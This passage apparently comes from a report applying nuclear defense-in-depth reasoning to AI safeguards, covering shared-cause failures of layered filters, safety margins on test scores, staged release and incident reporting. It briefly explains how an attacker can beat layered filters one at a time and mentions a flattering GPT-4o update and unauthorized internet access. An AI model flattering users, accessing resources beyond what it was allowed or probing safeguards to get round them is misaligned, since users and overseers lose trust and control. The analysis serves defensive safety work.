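| Four layers, all with the shared cause | 1 in 20 |
| Three layers with the shared cause and a fourth without it | 1 in 200 |

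Adding a fourth layer of the same kind improves the result very little, while adding one that the shared cause can't affect improves it tenfold. This is why functionally different backups are preferable to extra copies of the same software. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* acknowledges that the Fukushima accident, in which one tsunami defeated several layers, raised questions about how effective defense in depth is.

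Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the shared cause. In 100 tests of each, the engineers would expect about ten failures per layer whether or not the layers failed together. To detect the shared cause, they have to expose all three layers to the same challenges. With the 5 percent shared cause, 60 joint tests have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one triple failure, compared with 6 percent if the layers are independent. The joint tests have to include the shared cause. If nobody thinks of floods and all 60 tests use broken pipes, the layers will look independent.

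### What an extra barrier costs

Extra barriers cost money and take up maintenance time that could go to something else. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the structuralist approach served safety well but sometimes led to an excessive regulatory burden. They also observe that regulators act more readily when a PRA reveals a missing protection than when it shows that an existing one is unnecessary.

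A barrier can also cause accidents. Suppose a new automatic shutdown system would prevent nine tenths of the accidents that now damage the core 1×10⁻⁶ times a year. That saves 9×10⁻⁷ per year. But suppose that false alarms from the new system stop the plant once every two years, and each sudden stop has a two in a million chance of ending in core damage:

0.5 per year × 0.000002 = 1×10⁻⁶ per year.

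The system adds slightly more risk than it removes. Real protective equipment has also caused harm, as at the Moerdijk chemical plant and the Hatch reactor.

The analysts who add a barrier may also miss some of its failure modes. A thick wall, which doesn't need to detect anything or move, is likely to have fewer unforeseen failures than an automatic system with sensors and valves. Extra layers can also make people careless if each inspector assumes somebody else will catch a mistake.

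### A margin on a test score

Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to show what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer's judgment.

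The tank's margin was easy to interpret because the expected pressure and the limit were both in bar, and engineers can test at what pressure a tank bursts. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it scores 60 percent on a test of hacking skills, and its new model scores 40. The margin is 20 points, but nobody knows how much more harm a model would do at 60 than at 40. The danger might rise steadily between the two scores, or it might depend on one skill that the test doesn't cover.

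The same model's score can change a lot with a different harness (the software around the model), as GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses showed. Those results came from a test of games, but if a better harness had a similar effect on a hacking test, a 20-point safety margin would give no protection.

Some developers' frameworks have based buffers on training computation, a measurable quantity. For example, a developer that expects a dangerous ability to appear at a certain amount of computation might add safeguards at a sixth of that amount, to allow for some error in the forecast. But some of the cheap enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance on some tasks more than a sixfold increase in training computation would, so adding just one after release could use up the whole buffer.

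A developer could instead base the margin on its own record. Suppose it retests ten earlier models a year after their release, using the best new prompts and tools, and finds that their scores have risen by 5 to 25 points. A margin of 25 points would have been enough for all ten. If the next model resembles them, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its score will rise by more than any of theirs. This margin allows for abilities that testers miss, but it still doesn't link the score to harm. Researchers could come closer to measuring harm by testing how much more often people complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task when they have the model's help.

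Margins make most sense where the system's actions can be measured in physical or financial terms. If the online shop can survive a loss of $50,000 over a two-day weekend and caps its agent's refunds at $10,000 a day, it has a margin of $30,000 for any failure that goes through the capped payment system.

### Layers around a model

AI developers can also place safeguards one behind another. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run one filter on what users write and another on the replies, and have staff watch for suspicious accounts. In principle, this protects against dangerous requests that no one listed in advance, because a later safeguard may catch what an earlier one misses.

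The layers can easily share a weakness. If the company builds both filters from the model that answers the questions, all three may fail to recognize the same danger. If it trains them on the same examples, they may all miss whatever the examples left out. In either case, the three-layer calculation applies directly, and a third filter of the same kind would help very little.

Attackers make matters worse because, unlike floods, they look for gaps. Suppose three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten. Random attempts get past all three about once in 1,000 tries. But an attacker who can tell which layer stopped him, and can keep what worked against the earlier ones, needs only about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all. The company can make this harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request and by suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

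Two OpenAI incidents provide some evidence that checks on AI do fail together. The flattering GPT-4o update passed both the automated tests and the user trial. Expert testers had noticed something, but people decided not to act on it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, people also decided not to act on something a monitoring tool had flagged. Adding more checks wouldn't have helped much if the same people had dismissed those warnings too.

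These incidents became public because the protection failed, so they can't show how often safeguards fail together. A developer could find out more by sending the same set of difficult requests through all its safeguards and recording which ones fail on each request. Measuring each safeguard's failure rate separately, however precisely, wouldn't show whether they fail on the same requests.

### Staged release and monitoring

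In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Like a reactor's containment building, this limits the damage from a flaw even if no one knows what the flaw is.

Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users and an update harms one user in 10,000 each week. If the developer releases it to everyone, the update harms 50,000 people in the first week. If the developer starts with 1 percent of users, the update harms 500, which is still enough for someone to notice the pattern and stop the release.

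A staged release works less well for rare harms. If an update harms one user in 10 million, the developer has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no case during a week with 5 million users. It also works badly if the first group differs from later users, because trusted testers may never try what a criminal would try on the first day. A staged release gives no protection against an accident during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and none after a developer has published a model's files for anyone to copy.

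Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, as it does under the NRC's fifth principle. But monitoring doesn't stop an accident by itself, because somebody has to understand the alarm and act in time. In the NRC's terms, monitoring is mostly a programmatic activity, while a cap on payments is closer to a piece of equipment. In its guide, the NRC asks plant owners to justify replacing equipment with programmatic activities, and a developer that removes a cap because it has good monitoring is making the same kind of exchange.

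Developers can learn from each other's incidents through incident reports. The EU code requires its signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this helps other developers only if the authorities share what they learn. The level of harm that triggers a report also matters. The NRC can find precursors only because reactor owners have to report some events that hurt nobody. A rule limited to serious harm would probably not have required OpenAI to report the unauthorized internet access in late May, seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
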